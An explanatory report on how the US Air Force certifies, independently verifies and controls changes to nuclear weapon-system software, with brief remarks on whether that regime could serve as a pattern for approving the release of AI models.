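# Nuclear certification of weapon-system software as a precedent for controlling AI model releases

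## What is nuclear surety, and which software does it cover?

Nuclear surety is the US military's term for the safety, security and reliability of its nuclear weapon systems, and for the program that maintains them. A nuclear weapon system includes the weapon, the aircraft or missile that delivers it, and the special equipment, facilities, procedures and people that support them. Much of the system runs on software. The Air Force, which operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft, requires a team independent of the developer to analyse any software that can help arm, launch or release a weapon. A safety office must then approve the software, and units may install only the exact version it approved.

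Whenever AI developers finish a new version of a model, they face a related question of who has to agree before people start using it, and on what evidence. The nuclear regime is a detailed answer to that question, developed for a very different kind of software.

### The four standards

The Defense Department has set four standards for nuclear surety, and the Air Force derives its software rules from them. In plain words, and following the US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the military must take "positive measures" to:

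1. keep a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is in an accident or a crew has jettisoned it;
2. keep anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without an emergency war order or the direction of competent authority;
3. keep any of those same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. keep the weapons adequately secure.

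Prearming means configuring a weapon so that a later arming, launch or release will start the sequence that ends in a nuclear detonation. For the accident standard, the Air Force defines a significant nuclear yield as the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

None of the four standards mentions software, but two clearly apply to it. A back door hidden in launch software would threaten the standard on deliberate acts, and an honest mistake in the same code would threaten the standard on inadvertent ones. The Air Force therefore uses a special check, called cross-check analysis, to look for sabotage as well as error.

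According to the Department of Defense's *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996), "positive measures" cover design features, safety rules, procedures, physical security and coded controls. The department acknowledged that these measures give acceptable, not absolute, assurance. To judge what is acceptable, the Air Force grades the lifetime probability of an adverse nuclear event on a scale from one in ten to one in a trillion, and its severity from damage to a weapon up to a full-scale detonation. Ordinary military risk categories stop at "high", so the Air Force added "very high", "extreme" and "existential".

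The US Air Force treats full compliance with its safety design criteria as rigorous enough by itself, and asks for a probabilistic risk assessment only when a program departs from those criteria and relies on an alternative measure. Certification therefore mostly means meeting written criteria, so it matters a great deal whether those criteria suit the system that engineers are building.

### Who does what

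The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), amended in 2022, is the governing text for software. Its companion, the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2020), covers the weapon system as a whole.

The program manager, an officer or official who runs the acquisition and answers for its cost and schedule, is ultimately responsible for meeting the software requirements. The program manager picks the developer (the manual's Development Organization), which writes the software and documents its compliance. If the Safety Center asks for independent checking, the program manager also picks a verification team (the Verification Organization), which analyses and tests the software separately from the developer. The Safety Center must agree that the team is independent.

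The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides which requirements apply to a given piece of software and how much checking it needs. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction amended as recently as March 2026, the center is the service's independent agency for nuclear safety design certification, and it can later rescind a certification. It answers to the Chief of Safety, who oversees the surety of every nuclear weapon in the department's custody under the Air Force's policy directive on surety. The person who wants the software delivered on time therefore does not decide whether it is safe enough.

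The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center manages the overall certification program. A program manager who thinks an item needs certification, or that a change might affect a certified item, sends the Center a statement describing the item and its likely nuclear impact. The Center sends the statement to the offices concerned, which either find no impact or list the tasks the program must complete. When those tasks are done, the Center's commander signs a summary letter and the Center updates the official list of certified items.

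The last party is a committee, the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, which drafts the safety rules for each weapon system. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023) lists the group's permanent voting members as two Air Force commands, two offices of the Air Staff, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Energy Department. The chair comes from the Safety Center and votes only to break a tie. Other bodies, including the Navy and US Strategic Command, join when the subject involves their work.

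The group can only propose rules. An Under Secretary of Defense approves them, and no unit may carry out nuclear operations without approved rules. The service cannot relax the rules afterwards. In its rules for the Minuteman III missile, the US Air Force acknowledges that it may not change them unilaterally or issue less restrictive guidance. Some rules apply to every weapon. For example, the Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) forbids intentionally exposing a nuclear weapon to an abnormal environment except in an emergency. Other rules are safeguards specific to one system.

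### Certifying the design and certifying the unit

The Air Force splits nuclear certification into two elements. Design certification concerns the item, and it has up to four components:

| Component | What it establishes | Who grants or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The item and the weapon fit together physically, functionally and in the environments they share | Nuclear Weapons Center |
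| Nuclear safety design | The hardware, software or facility meets the safety design criteria | Safety Center |
| Weapon system safety rules | Operating restrictions keep the system within the four standards | Under Secretary of Defense, on the Surety Group's proposal |
| Technical orders | The written procedures for operating and maintaining the item are complete, accurate and safe | The agency that manages those orders |

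Approval of the software thus falls under nuclear safety design, and a favourable study by the Surety Group cannot stand in for it.

In operational certification, the command that will use the system trains a unit's personnel for the mission and in nuclear surety, and certifies them in a reliability program that continuously evaluates anyone working with nuclear weapons. The command gives the unit a "Ready" rating after an initial inspection. An item becomes nuclear-certified once its design certification is complete and the first unit has passed. Later units undergo their own inspections before the Air Force considers them nuclear-capable.

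An item with only its design certified is not allowed to support nuclear operations. It may still go to units for training, and the US Air Force also allows early fielding when a conventional mission needs the item. The service restricts a particular use, so the same software can be in daily service on conventional missions and still be barred from the nuclear one.

### From a crew member's hand to the weapon

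The Air Force starts from the concept of a Critical Signal to decide which software needs the strictest treatment. A Critical Signal is an action or transfer of information that deliberately helps a weapon system perform a function that readies a nuclear weapon for use, or deliberately helps disable such a function to make the weapon safe. The manual has seven types of Critical Signal.

| Critical Signal | What it does |
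|---|---|
| Authorize | Unlocks the use of the weapon, typically through a code entered in a Permissive Action Link, a device that blocks arming or launch until it receives the code |
| Prearm, and consent to prearm | Gives the first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission |
| Launch | Starts the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon |
| Release | Separates the weapon from an aircraft |
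| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system |
| Navigation Validation | Confirms the location of the target before the fuze can work, and protects the targeting data |
| Safing Command | Puts the weapon in a state in which launch or release cannot lead to a nuclear detonation |

Each of these functions begins with human intent, meaning the action of an authorized person. When a bomber crew has orders to prearm its weapon, a crew member operates a control, and software reads the control and turns that action into data. Prearming depends on a particular data pattern, the Prearm unique signal. The developer must not store this pattern in the code in a directly usable form, and the software may assemble it only as a result of the operator's action. The software then sends the pattern to the weapon over digital buses, perhaps through several processors,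 and must afterward overwrite every memory location that held it.

The crew can still go back until launch or release. The software may issue the final signal for either step only after people have given two distinct affirmations that could not be accidental. Prearming followed by release or launch satisfies this rule. Prearming plus authorization also satisfies it, unless the crew entered the authorization code before the mission began. After both affirmations, the US Air Force lets the software issue the final signal automatically.

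Withdrawing intent must take only one human action, after which the software returns the system to its earlier state and sends a Safing Command ahead of all other messages. The software must do the same when it detects a fault it cannot recover from. In the case of a fault, the Air Force treats human intent as implicit, so software may make a weapon safe without human action, but it may never begin to ready one that way. For example, designers are to avoid a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless somebody throws a switch to stop it.

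The Air Force uses the same asymmetry to separate safety from reliability. Losing a prearm signal on its way to the weapon is a reliability failure that leaves the system no less safe, while losing the crew's cancellation is a safety failure. When the main software is hard to trust, the manual allows a small separate device whose only job is to switch off every critical function if a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor stops. The developer then has less to prove about the reliability of the large program, because a crash ends in a safe state. This works only for functions that the system can still undo, such as consent to prearm.

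### Which components count

The program office has to trace each Critical Signal from human intent to the function it activates, listing every component along the way, how each could affect the signal, and what protects the signal. Under the manual, software is nuclear critical only if it can affect a Critical Signal or stop a Safing Command. A component affects a signal if it is designed to interpret the signal, or if it could alter the signal in a way that would wrongly activate a critical function or keep the system from returning to safety. The alteration test does not apply where the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid.

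The manual's example is a converter that changes a prearm signal from one digital form to another. If the signal is encrypted and the converter cannot interpret the contents, it cannot alter them in a purposeful way and has no safety impact on the signal. If the converter were built to decode the message and act on its meaning, it would be nuclear critical software. The classification does not depend on the program's size or sophistication.

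Components on the harmless side of this line are still covered by the regime. An update to the encrypted converter can still require retesting, and ordinary software that shares unprotected memory with nuclear critical software must go through the same cross-check analysis. The regime also covers software that monitors a weapon's use, test programs for the weapon's interfaces, and purpose-built software for facility equipment such as the hoists that lift weapons. There are exceptions for facilities, including one for commercially licensed or open-source software that has been on the market for at least five years.

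Aircraft mission planning software does not need nuclear safety design certification, because a person establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. This exclusion might also apply to planning tools that use machine learning. The reasoning is sound for unauthorized signals, but it assumes that the person entering the data exercises judgment and does not just copy the planning software's output. Certifying the weapon's own software cannot guarantee that.

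The Air Force's manuals cover only the Air Force's own responsibilities. Under the Department of Defense's *Safety Studies and Reviews* (1996), each military department, such as the Navy, evaluates the systems in its charge through its own safety group. The Energy Department qualifies the software that it produces and maintains for the equipment it supplies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which supplies keys, codes and algorithms, also certifies its own software. The Air Force accepts software from these two agencies without further design certification if it runs in an environment identical to the one in which the agency qualified it, including the same processor clock rate and compiler.

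### Learned models, and two separate questions

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that are set by training on data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can have many billions of weights. During training, a computer runs the model on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to move the output closer to a target. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, so it also changes the weights. The code that runs a model may be short and readable, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on the weights, and nobody can yet work out everything a model will do by examining them. Model release is the decision to put a particular version into use, whether by the public, one company or a military unit.

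Under its nuclear rules, the Air Force counts scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files as software when they affect what a weapon system does. On any natural reading, this definition also covers AI model weights.

The Air Force might or might not be able to certify a learned model for use inside a nuclear weapon system under criteria written for conventional code. That question is separate from whether the regime is a useful pattern for releasing models elsewhere, above all in the armed forces, where most software has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A requirement that auditors be able to read the source code might keep a model out of a bomber's release system without affecting whether an independent office should be able to refuse a logistics model. Conversely, a learned model might be certifiable for nuclear use even if the regime is a poor pattern elsewhere.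 Nuclear surety starts from four short standards and seven kinds of signal, so its engineers know which events they have to prevent, while the developer of a general-purpose model has no such list.

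## How does an independent team check nuclear critical software?

A verification team from a separate organization starts checking nuclear critical software while the developer is still writing it. The team works out its own list of what the software must and must not do, reads the source code, runs the program on the kind of hardware the weapon system uses, and reports to the Safety Center. Finally, it rebuilds the software from the source code and compares the result with the copy the developer delivered.

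Developers also test their own software, often with automated tests that run after every change. The US Air Force does not consider this sufficient for nuclear critical software, because Defense Department policy calls for additional safeguards around nuclear weapons. American and European aviation regulators also prescribe independent verification for aircraft, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires it for power plant software.

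The procedure comes from two chapters of the Air Force's 2020 software manual, as amended in 2022, and a newer text may change it. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that the Safety Center has since gathered more than 80 weapons safety experts for three days to rewrite the manual, partly to give acquisition programs more flexibility in development.

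Suppose that a bomber's weapon software includes a module whose only job is to validate prearm commands. Another part of the program turns a crew member's action at the prearm control into a command word, a fixed pattern of 32 ones and zeros, and passes it to the module. The module checks that the word is correct and that the conditions for prearming hold, and only then passes the command on toward the weapon.

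### From the certification plan to a test

The starting point is the Certification Requirements Plan, which sets out the requirements a program must meet to obtain certification. The verification team turns the plan into tests in three steps:

1. It derives nuclear safety objectives, which are high-level goals, from the plan's requirements. An objective may simply repeat a requirement.
2. It breaks each objective down into nuclear safety requirements, the most detailed statements that it will check.
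3. It designs test procedures and tools from those detailed requirements.

One objective for the prearm module might be to pass on a prearm command only after a crew member has acted and only if every precondition holds. The detailed requirements would then be to reject a damaged command word, check the state of the weapon system before passing the command on, alert the crew if that check fails, and cancel the command after a single action by the crew.

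The team can turn the requirement on damaged words into a test. The US Air Force wants the developer to choose bit patterns so that an error in two bits can never produce another valid value. It also forbids patterns that are all ones or all zeros, which a failed memory chip or a broken connection could easily produce. A 32-bit word has 32 possible one-bit errors and 496 possible two-bit errors, so the team can feed the module all 528 damaged versions and confirm that it rejects every one.

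The team also has to trace each level to the one before it, in both directions. It must show that the objectives cover every requirement in the plan and that every objective comes from at least one of those requirements. It then does the same between the objectives and the detailed requirements, and traces the procedures as well. The team finds requirements that nobody planned to test by working downward, and tests that a developer could reasonably refuse to satisfy, because they have no basis in the rules, by working upward.

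All of this goes into a verification plan, along with a description of the team's independence and a list of its tools. The Safety Center must approve the plan before the team carries it out, although the team may submit it in portions. Advance approval makes it harder for a team to decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. Afterward, the team sends its report directly to the Safety Center, with the result of each procedure and the name of the person who ran it.

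The Air Force also sets rules for how the team examines the software:

- It reads the source code, the text that programmers write, and may not rely on documents and design models alone. A document can describe a program that differs from the one the developer wrote. Even code that a tool generated automatically has to be intelligible and easy to audit.
- It examines the version that the program office expects the Safety Center to certify, so an early prototype cannot stand in for the finished product.
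- It uses data that represent real operations, and does its final checks on hardware equivalent to the production hardware or on a simulation that is demonstrably equivalent. Some faults appear only with realistic inputs or on the real processor.

The team needs to read the code and run it. The Air Force considers analysis and inspection generally enough to show that software meets the requirements, but believes that running the software is more likely to reveal strange behaviour, particularly in a complex system.

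### Three kinds of checking

The Safety Center can ask for Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the less demanding Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), or regression testing, which is a selective retest after a change. Each component of a complex update may need a different kind of check.

| | Regression testing | Technical evaluation | Cross-check analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
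| Typical trigger | An update that is unlikely to affect nuclear functions | A component that carries, supports or tests nuclear functions without controlling them | A component that initiates, affects or validates a Critical Signal |
| What the check must show | The change has not disturbed Critical Signals | The software does what the manual requires | The software does what the manual requires, and nothing else that could violate nuclear safety |
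| Flaws in question | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental and deliberate |
| Who does the work | The developer, or another organization that the program office names | An independent verification team | An independent verification team |
| Where the tests come from | The developer's existing tests | The team, the developer or both | The team itself, for sabotage and unintended actions |
| Sharing laboratories with the developer | Allowed | Allowed, but not at the same time | Allowed only with a justification and government-approved oversight, and not at the same time |

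The prearm module needs cross-check analysis because it validates a Critical Signal. The converter from the previous section only carries an encrypted signal that it cannot interpret. Its software needs technical evaluation if a developer wrote it specifically for the weapon system. A later update to the converter might need only regression testing.

Technical evaluation covers many components that a layperson might not think of as nuclear, including software that moves targeting data around the aircraft and most software that supplies navigation information. It also covers test equipment that could wrongly pass a damaged part, because a weapon system with an undetected fault might fail to return to a safe state.

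The US Air Force's navigation rules show how redundancy can shift checking from individual sources to the software that combines them. If a weapon system uses two independent sources that rely on different physical phenomena, such as an inertial system and a radar, the sources may not need technical evaluation, since an error in one should make it disagree with the other. The software that combines them would most likely need cross-check analysis, because the weapon depends on it for a valid position.

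The type of check also depends on human involvement. A security component that works together with a person needs technical evaluation, while one that is solely responsible for protecting the weapon, without human intervention, needs cross-check analysis. In both cases the Safety Center may instead accept certification by the National Security Agency or another government agency.

Regression testing is the lightest check, and the only one the developer may carry out. It applies when the developer has not changed the nuclear critical code and the Safety Center has independently judged that the change is unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The developer must run all its existing tests showing that Critical Signals operate only with authorization, that Safing Commands always work, and that the connections between the updated software and the more sensitive software behave properly. The Air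 Force wants these tests to focus on the connections, because a test of the whole system may be too coarse to expose an error in one of them.

### "And nothing else"

In a technical evaluation, the team establishes that the software performs its functions as the manual requires. In a cross-check analysis, the team must also show that the system performs authorized functions when it receives authorization, "and nothing else". The U.S. Air Force standard *MIL-STD-1822A* defines the analysis and gives its purpose as ensuring that a program "cannot perform in any way that could contribute to a nuclear safety violation".

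Showing that software cannot do something prohibited is much harder than showing that it performs correctly. Analytic Design Laboratories, a company that proposed to build software tools for cross-check analysis, used a nuclear missile as its example. An ordinary test can verify that the missile launches after it accepts the authorization codes. The cross-check team has to verify that the missile cannot launch without them, and engineers conventionally call such negative requirements untestable. The company had a commercial interest in making this argument, but simple arithmetic supports it.

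The prearm module takes in a 32-bit word, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a fast computer could try them all. If the word had 64 bits, a computer that tried a billion values every second would need almost 600 years. These figures leave out the order in which words arrive and the state of the rest of the aircraft, both of which could change what the module does.

The Air Force accepts exhaustive testing when there are few enough cases to test. For example, it restricts wear-leveling, which moves data around in flash memory to spread out the wear, because the changing addresses reduce confidence in earlier checks. A developer may still use wear-leveling in sensitive memory if somebody can test every possible combination of addresses. Nobody can test most software this way, so the team has to reason about the code as well as run it.

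Suppose that someone on the developer's staff has hidden a condition in the prearm module that makes it skip its precondition check when an unrelated counter reaches a certain value. The module would still reject all 528 damaged words. It would also refuse to prearm in every test where a precondition was missing, unless the counter happened to hold that value. A saboteur would try to put a flaw where the tests do not look, whereas an accidental error would be there only by chance. The Air Force assumes that flaws are unintentional in technical evaluation, but not in cross-check analysis.

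The module's design helps the cross-check team find the hidden condition. The lowest-level components that start or pass on a Critical Signal may have only that purpose, so the module should be short, and a reader can check which requirement each line serves. The US Air Force also bans unused code and recommends statement coverage testing, in which a tool records which statements run during the tests. The statement that skips the check would probably never run during those tests, and the developer would have to remove it or explain it.

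Code that the tests cover can still hide sabotage. A careful saboteur could work the same condition into a line of arithmetic that runs in every test, and the tool would mark the line as covered even though nobody had tried the value that triggers it. The team then depends on someone reading the line and noticing that it does more than it should, which is feasible for a small module but becomes less so as the program grows.

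The Defense Department's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) also separates accident from intent for whole weapon systems. It calls for one analysis of inadvertent launch and another of unauthorized launch, meaning a deliberate launch without orders. Analysts of inadvertent launch usually work from estimates of probability or from fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts of unauthorized launch examine the human actions that could defeat the design's safeguards. The department restricts their reports, which could help someone defeat those safeguards, to people with a strict need to know.

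The department concedes that nobody can completely rule out either kind of launch, and cross-check analysis has a similar limit. The Air Force words its requirement as an absolute, but in practice it gets the judgment of a skilled team that looked for a violation and did not find one.

### Who counts as independent?

For both technical evaluation and cross-check analysis, the team must be independent of the developer managerially, financially and technically. Its judgment is of little use if it shares the developer's interests or blind spots.

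Managerial separation is the easiest kind to check. The verification team and the developer cannot belong to the same corporate entity. If both are government organizations, their chains of command must not meet below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. Otherwise, a manager responsible for the developer's deadline could pressure the verification team, which has the power to delay it.

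The Air Force does not define financial independence in detail. The ban on a common corporate owner addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a company would lose money if its own verifiers found a serious problem. Technical independence means the team uses its own people, tools and methods, so that it does not repeat a mistake in the developer's approach.

The US Air Force also bars former members of the verification team from joining the developer's team on the same program for three years or the time between the last two official operational releases, whichever is longer. The program office must write this rule into the developer's contract, and it can use employment records to show compliance.

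Without the hiring bar, a verifier could join the developer and tell it how the team tests and where it tends not to look. A verifier who hoped for a job with the developer might also go easy on its code. The release-cycle clause prevents a program that updates its software slowly from waiting until the bar expires and then hiring the people who checked the current version.

The bar only keeps former verifiers off the development team, so a contractor may hire them for other work. The Air Force also does not prohibit a programmer from leaving the developer to join the verification team. That person's knowledge of the code would be useful, but they might end up checking their own work.

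Everyone on the verification team must sign a nondisclosure agreement covering its requirements, procedures, processes and methods. The ban on team members working for the developer eventually expires, but the agreement also covers people who never join the developer and might tell someone who does about the tests. The program office should also give the Safety Center a review of the team's activity at least once a year, so that the center does not have to rely on a description of the team's independence written at the start of a long program.

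A weakness of this arrangement is that the team, though independent of the developer, is chosen by the program office, which wants the software on schedule. The Air Force compensates by giving the Safety Center a say in the choice, the power to approve the verification plan, and a direct copy of the results. These measures make it difficult for a program office to hide a bad report, but they do less to stop it from choosing a team known for being easy to work with.

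### Separate tools and secret tests

The verification team normally uses the same tools as the developer to build the program from source code, but it must obtain its own copies. The most important tool is the compiler, which translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. The developer should supply only essential tools and data, and the team should get everything else from the original provider, such as the compiler's vendor.

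A tampered-with compiler could insert instructions that aren't in the source code. If the team used the developer's copy, its own build would contain the same hidden instructions and the team would see nothing wrong. The rule on test tools has a similar purpose, because a faulty or corrupted tool from the developer could report that every test had passed.

If the two organizations have to share expensive facilities, such as laboratories that connect the software to real aircraft hardware, the team must describe the extra measures that preserve its independence. For cross-check analysis, the team must also protect its own work from sabotage by keeping the source code, tools and test procedures in a secure record system in which nobody can forge a change or deny having made one. Otherwise, someone who could not hide a flaw from the tests might alter the tests.

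The team may not share its methods, plans, configurations or other test data with the developer, and its final report must explain how it avoided doing so. If the developer knew the tests, it could make the software pass them without making it safe. This could happen without bad intent, since programmers under pressure tend to fix the cases they know the team will test. A saboteur who knew the tests could put a flaw where they would not find it.

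Information may pass from the developer to the team. In a technical evaluation, the team may borrow the developer's test procedures but cannot give its updated versions back. In a cross-check analysis, the team must write its own requirements and procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions before the program office may show it what the developer has written on the subject. This keeps the team from starting with the developer's idea of what could go wrong, which a saboteur might have shaped.

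### Reporting defects and suspected sabotage

Secrecy creates a problem when the team finds a defect, because the developer has to learn enough to fix it. The US Air Force handles this with discrepancy reports. The team must write one for every error it finds in the design, code or documentation of the software the developer has submitted for release. Each report should trace to one of the detailed safety requirements, and it should not contain information that would let the developer work out how the team found the error.

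The team might report that the prearm module can pass on a command when a precondition is missing. It would not say which values it had tried or which tool had flagged the line. The developer would then need to look for the underlying cause, whereas with more detail it might patch only the case that failed. However, a developer who cannot reproduce a fault may take longer to fix it, or may fix the wrong thing, and the team then has to test again.

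The Air Force wants to keep the team's detailed requirements from the developer, but the reports that go to the developer should trace to those requirements. This conflict may be mild in practice, because the requirements derive from a plan the program already has, and the procedures are more sensitive than the requirements.

The team should report ordinary defects to the program office and may also report them directly to the Safety Center. The center or its delegate, rather than the developer, judges whether each defect affects safety, and the developer must fix or mitigate those that do.

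If a defect looks like sabotage, the team must report it directly to the Safety Center. At first, the suspect could be anyone with access to the program, so a report sent through the developer or the program office might reach the person responsible, who could destroy evidence or explain the flaw away. Even an innocent program manager has a reason to hope that an odd piece of code is a mistake, because an investigation could stop the program.

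The Air Force does not explain how a verifier should tell sabotage from error, and the two can look identical in source code. For example, the condition hidden in the prearm module might be a testing aid that someone forgot to remove after an early laboratory test. The reporting rule depends only on how the flaw looks, so the team does not need to prove intent before reporting it to the Safety Center.

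### Rebuilding the software

Even if the team has read the prearm module's source code, found it clean and tested it thoroughly, the aircraft could still run altered software. It runs the machine code that the developer's compiler produced, and somebody with access to the developer's computers could have changed that file after the programmers finished their work.

The team should therefore finish both technical evaluation and cross-check analysis by rebuilding the software:

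1. It compiles the source code that it has examined, using the tools that it obtained independently.
2. It compares the result, bit for bit, with the file that the developer delivered.
3. If necessary, it disassembles the files, which means translating the machine code back into instructions that a person can read, and compares their contents.

If the files match, the team can apply everything it learned from the source code to the file the developer delivered. If they differ, the team has to find out why. The difference may be harmless, since some compilers write the date or a folder name into their output, but an instruction that appears only in the developer's file would need a strong justification.

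The comparison works only if the same source code always produces the same machine code. The US Air Force asks developers to make their software reproducible for reasons like this. It rejects just-in-time compilation, which translates parts of a program while it runs, because the resulting machine code can vary from one run to the next.

A similar check applies to the programmable chips in some weapon components. The developer loads a file that configures the chip's circuits, and the team must verify that this file matches the source description of the circuits. For a custom-made chip, the team must verify that the production chip is logically equivalent to its source, because the manufacturer could have added circuits after receiving the design. The Air Force requires both checks, but it says only that the team "should" compare ordinary software bit for bit.

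Rebuilding does not catch every kind of tampering. If the seller has corrupted the compiler, and the developer and the verification team have both bought the same version, the two files will contain the same hidden instructions and will match. The Air Force therefore requires the developer to acquire its compilers in a way that prevents anyone from inserting malicious code, for example through blind buys, in which the seller does not know that the customer is building a nuclear weapon system. A seller could still corrupt every copy, but it could not single out the one that the Air Force will use.

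## How is certified software frozen, and who may change it?

The verification team's findings apply only to the file it checked. If a programmer later changes one line, or somebody swaps the file on its way to the aircraft, the weapon system will run software that nobody has examined. The Air Force controls intended changes through its certification process, which requires several offices to agree. To guard against tampering, it uses technical controls on how people store, move, load and run the software.

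### Proposing a change

An item is always in one of four phases until the US Air Force retires or decertifies it. In each phase, the Air Force gives at least one party outside the program office the power to refuse.

| Phase | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: does the change need certification, and what would that involve? | The program manager, in an impact statement | The offices that own each part of certification | Any of these offices, by declining to sign the plan |
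| Execution: does the evidence meet the plan? | The program manager, who submits the evidence | Each office for its own part, and then the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center | Any office, by withholding its letter |
| Fielding: may units have it? | The program manager, who recommends release | The command that will use the item | The using command, which may also add restrictions |
| Sustainment: is the fielded item still sound? | Units and inspectors, who report problems | The program manager and the certifying offices | The Safety Center, which can rescind its certification |

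Suppose the developer wants to change the prearm module from the previous section. The program office writes a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes the change and gives the program manager's view of its possible effects on the fit with the weapon, safety design, safety rules, technical orders, and the training and inspection of units. Because the module handles a Critical Signal, the US Air Force also wants the statement to include the analysis that traces each signal from the crew member to the weapon, in enough detail to show which signals the change might affect.

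The program manager must submit the statement at least 45 days before requesting bids, or before an equivalent milestone, so that the program can still write the certification requirements into the contract. If the requirements arrived after the developer had designed the change, the program manager would have a strong reason to argue that they did not apply.

The process starts only if someone, usually the program manager, recognizes that a change matters, and the program manager has a schedule to keep. The Air Force has some protection against missed or unreported changes. The using command looks for operational changes that affect certified systems, and the Nuclear Weapons Center helps program offices decide whether they need to enter the process. Units also compare the software they hold with an official list, so a new version that did not go through the process should not match.

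If the offices find an impact, the Nuclear Weapons Center drafts a basic version of the Certification Requirements Plan, which lists the tasks to complete. The program manager then adds how and when the program will complete them. The Safety Center must approve the parts on safety design and safety rules, all the offices concerned sign, and the Nuclear Weapons Center approves the whole plan. Any revision needs a new round of signatures, which makes it hard for a program to drop an inconvenient task.

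### Getting the signatures

The program office collects its evidence in a Nuclear Surety Evaluation and sends it to the Safety Center, which decides whether to issue a certification letter. The other offices send letters for their own parts. For example, the using command confirms in writing that the first unit has completed its training and inspection.

The commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs last, and only after the program has completed every action in the plan. The commander therefore cannot sign without the Safety Center's letter, no matter how much the program manager or the using command wants the software. The US Air Force also separates these interests at the top of the department, where the officials who oversee acquisition are not responsible for nuclear surety.

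The US Air Force lets the Nuclear Weapons Center division that runs the certification process waive documentation requirements, and the required documents include the certification letters themselves. Read literally, this would let the division waive the Safety Center's letter. That is probably not the intention, since the commander can still sign only after the actions recorded in the letters are complete.

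### Deviations and unfinished software

A program office that cannot meet a requirement should obtain a deviation, which is formal permission to depart from it. An office might need one because its software runs on an old processor that lacks a feature the manual demands. The US Air Force advises programs to obtain a deviation even if they are unsure whether they can comply. A program office may not submit its final software for certification until it has approval for every departure.

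The program manager must list each deviation in the Nuclear Surety Evaluation, rate the likelihood and consequences of the risk it creates, and explain how the program will reduce that risk. The level of management specified in the acquisition rules must then formally accept the risk. Before the software can be certified, the Safety Center must also approve the deviation and decide whether to issue its letter. The U.S. Air Force (2020) assigns an office in each major command to a reporting program for nuclear surety deviations, so deviations should still be tracked after they are approved.

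The Safety Center can attach restrictions to its approval. These appear in the item's entry in the official list, and the program manager must make sure they also appear in the technical orders that crews and maintainers follow.

The Air Force is less tolerant of a "partial" release than of a deviation, which someone has assessed and accepted. A partial release is software with known defects that the program office submits in the hope of fixing them in a later version. The Safety Center may reject such a release, particularly if the defects affect nuclear safety. It also tells programs that submitting one will save no time, because it certifies the release as a whole. Developers may still deliver unfinished versions for testing during development.

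### Releasing the software and listing it

Once the software has its signatures, the program manager recommends release and the using command authorizes it. The program manager may then send a modification to units only through a time compliance technical order, a written directive to make a one-time change. A squadron that finds a better setting cannot apply it on its own. In safety rules that covered the B-2A bomber, the U.S. Air Force (2001) had already forbidden modifying any aircraft system that affects nuclear surety without the service's approval.

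The Master Nuclear Certification List, an online database, is the US Air Force's sole authority on the certification status of equipment, hardware, software and facilities. Each entry is labeled "Design" if the item has only its design certification, or "Nuclear" if units may use it in nuclear operations. The Nuclear Weapons Center updates the list on the last working day of every month, or sooner if operations require it, and units with a nuclear mission must review the changes at least monthly.

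There are several ways for an item to lose its standing:

- The Air Force may restrict a single item at any time and for any reason, such as damage. The entry shows that item's serial number, and the certification of the design stays in force.
- Anyone who thinks that an item is obsolete may ask the Center to remove it. The administrators first get the agreement of the commands that use it, and they keep an archived copy of the entry.
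- If the Safety Center rescinds its certification, the item no longer has the approval that the rest of the process depends on.

After release, the Air Force watches for problems through inspections, test results and deficiency reports, including nuclear safety reports code-named Dull Sword. If a report leads to a modification, the software goes back to the identification phase. Neither the certification instruction nor the software manual has a separate route for urgent fixes to nuclear critical software. A unit might therefore have to keep a version with a known flaw until the new one is certified, although the Air Force could restrict use of the flawed version.

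### Checking installed software against the list

Under a 2025 US Air Force supplement for the Warner Robins Air Logistics Complex, designated monitors survey all the nuclear-certified equipment in their units at least once a year. To check that a unit's software is the version on the list, a monitor compares its computer program identification number and part number with the list entry. For the F-35A fighter, monitors use the aircraft's software data loadout instead.

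If even one character differs, the monitor must treat the item as uncertified until somebody resolves the discrepancy. A missing number does not count as a discrepancy if the others are correct. The unit may not mark an item to show that it is certified. One good reason for this rule is that a sticker could stay on the item after the list changed.

This check is simple enough for a large organization to do routinely, but it only confirms that the file has the right identifying numbers. If someone altered the file without changing those numbers, the survey would not detect the change.

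### Protecting the file itself

To protect the file's contents from the start, the US Air Force requires the developer to keep its work in the same kind of unforgeable record system that the cross-check team uses. Investigators can then find out who added any unexplained line and when.

The software is most exposed when it leaves the developer's secure facility. If it travels over a network or by radio, the developer must protect it with encryption, a digital signature or a similar method. A weapon system is exempt if it stores its software in a form nobody can corrupt and verifies it at every restart. A program that neglects this protection may face much more work later, because any system that could modify the software in transit might itself need cross-check analysis.

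The rules for physical media depend on whether the media can be rewritten. For a flash drive, the developer must add protection that reveals tampering, such as a digital signature. For a write-once disc, the developer must use a fresh disc, record everything in one session and then close the disc so that nobody can add to it. The developer must also compare the disc with the original, using a different program from the one that wrote the disc, because a faulty or corrupted writing program could wrongly report that the two match.

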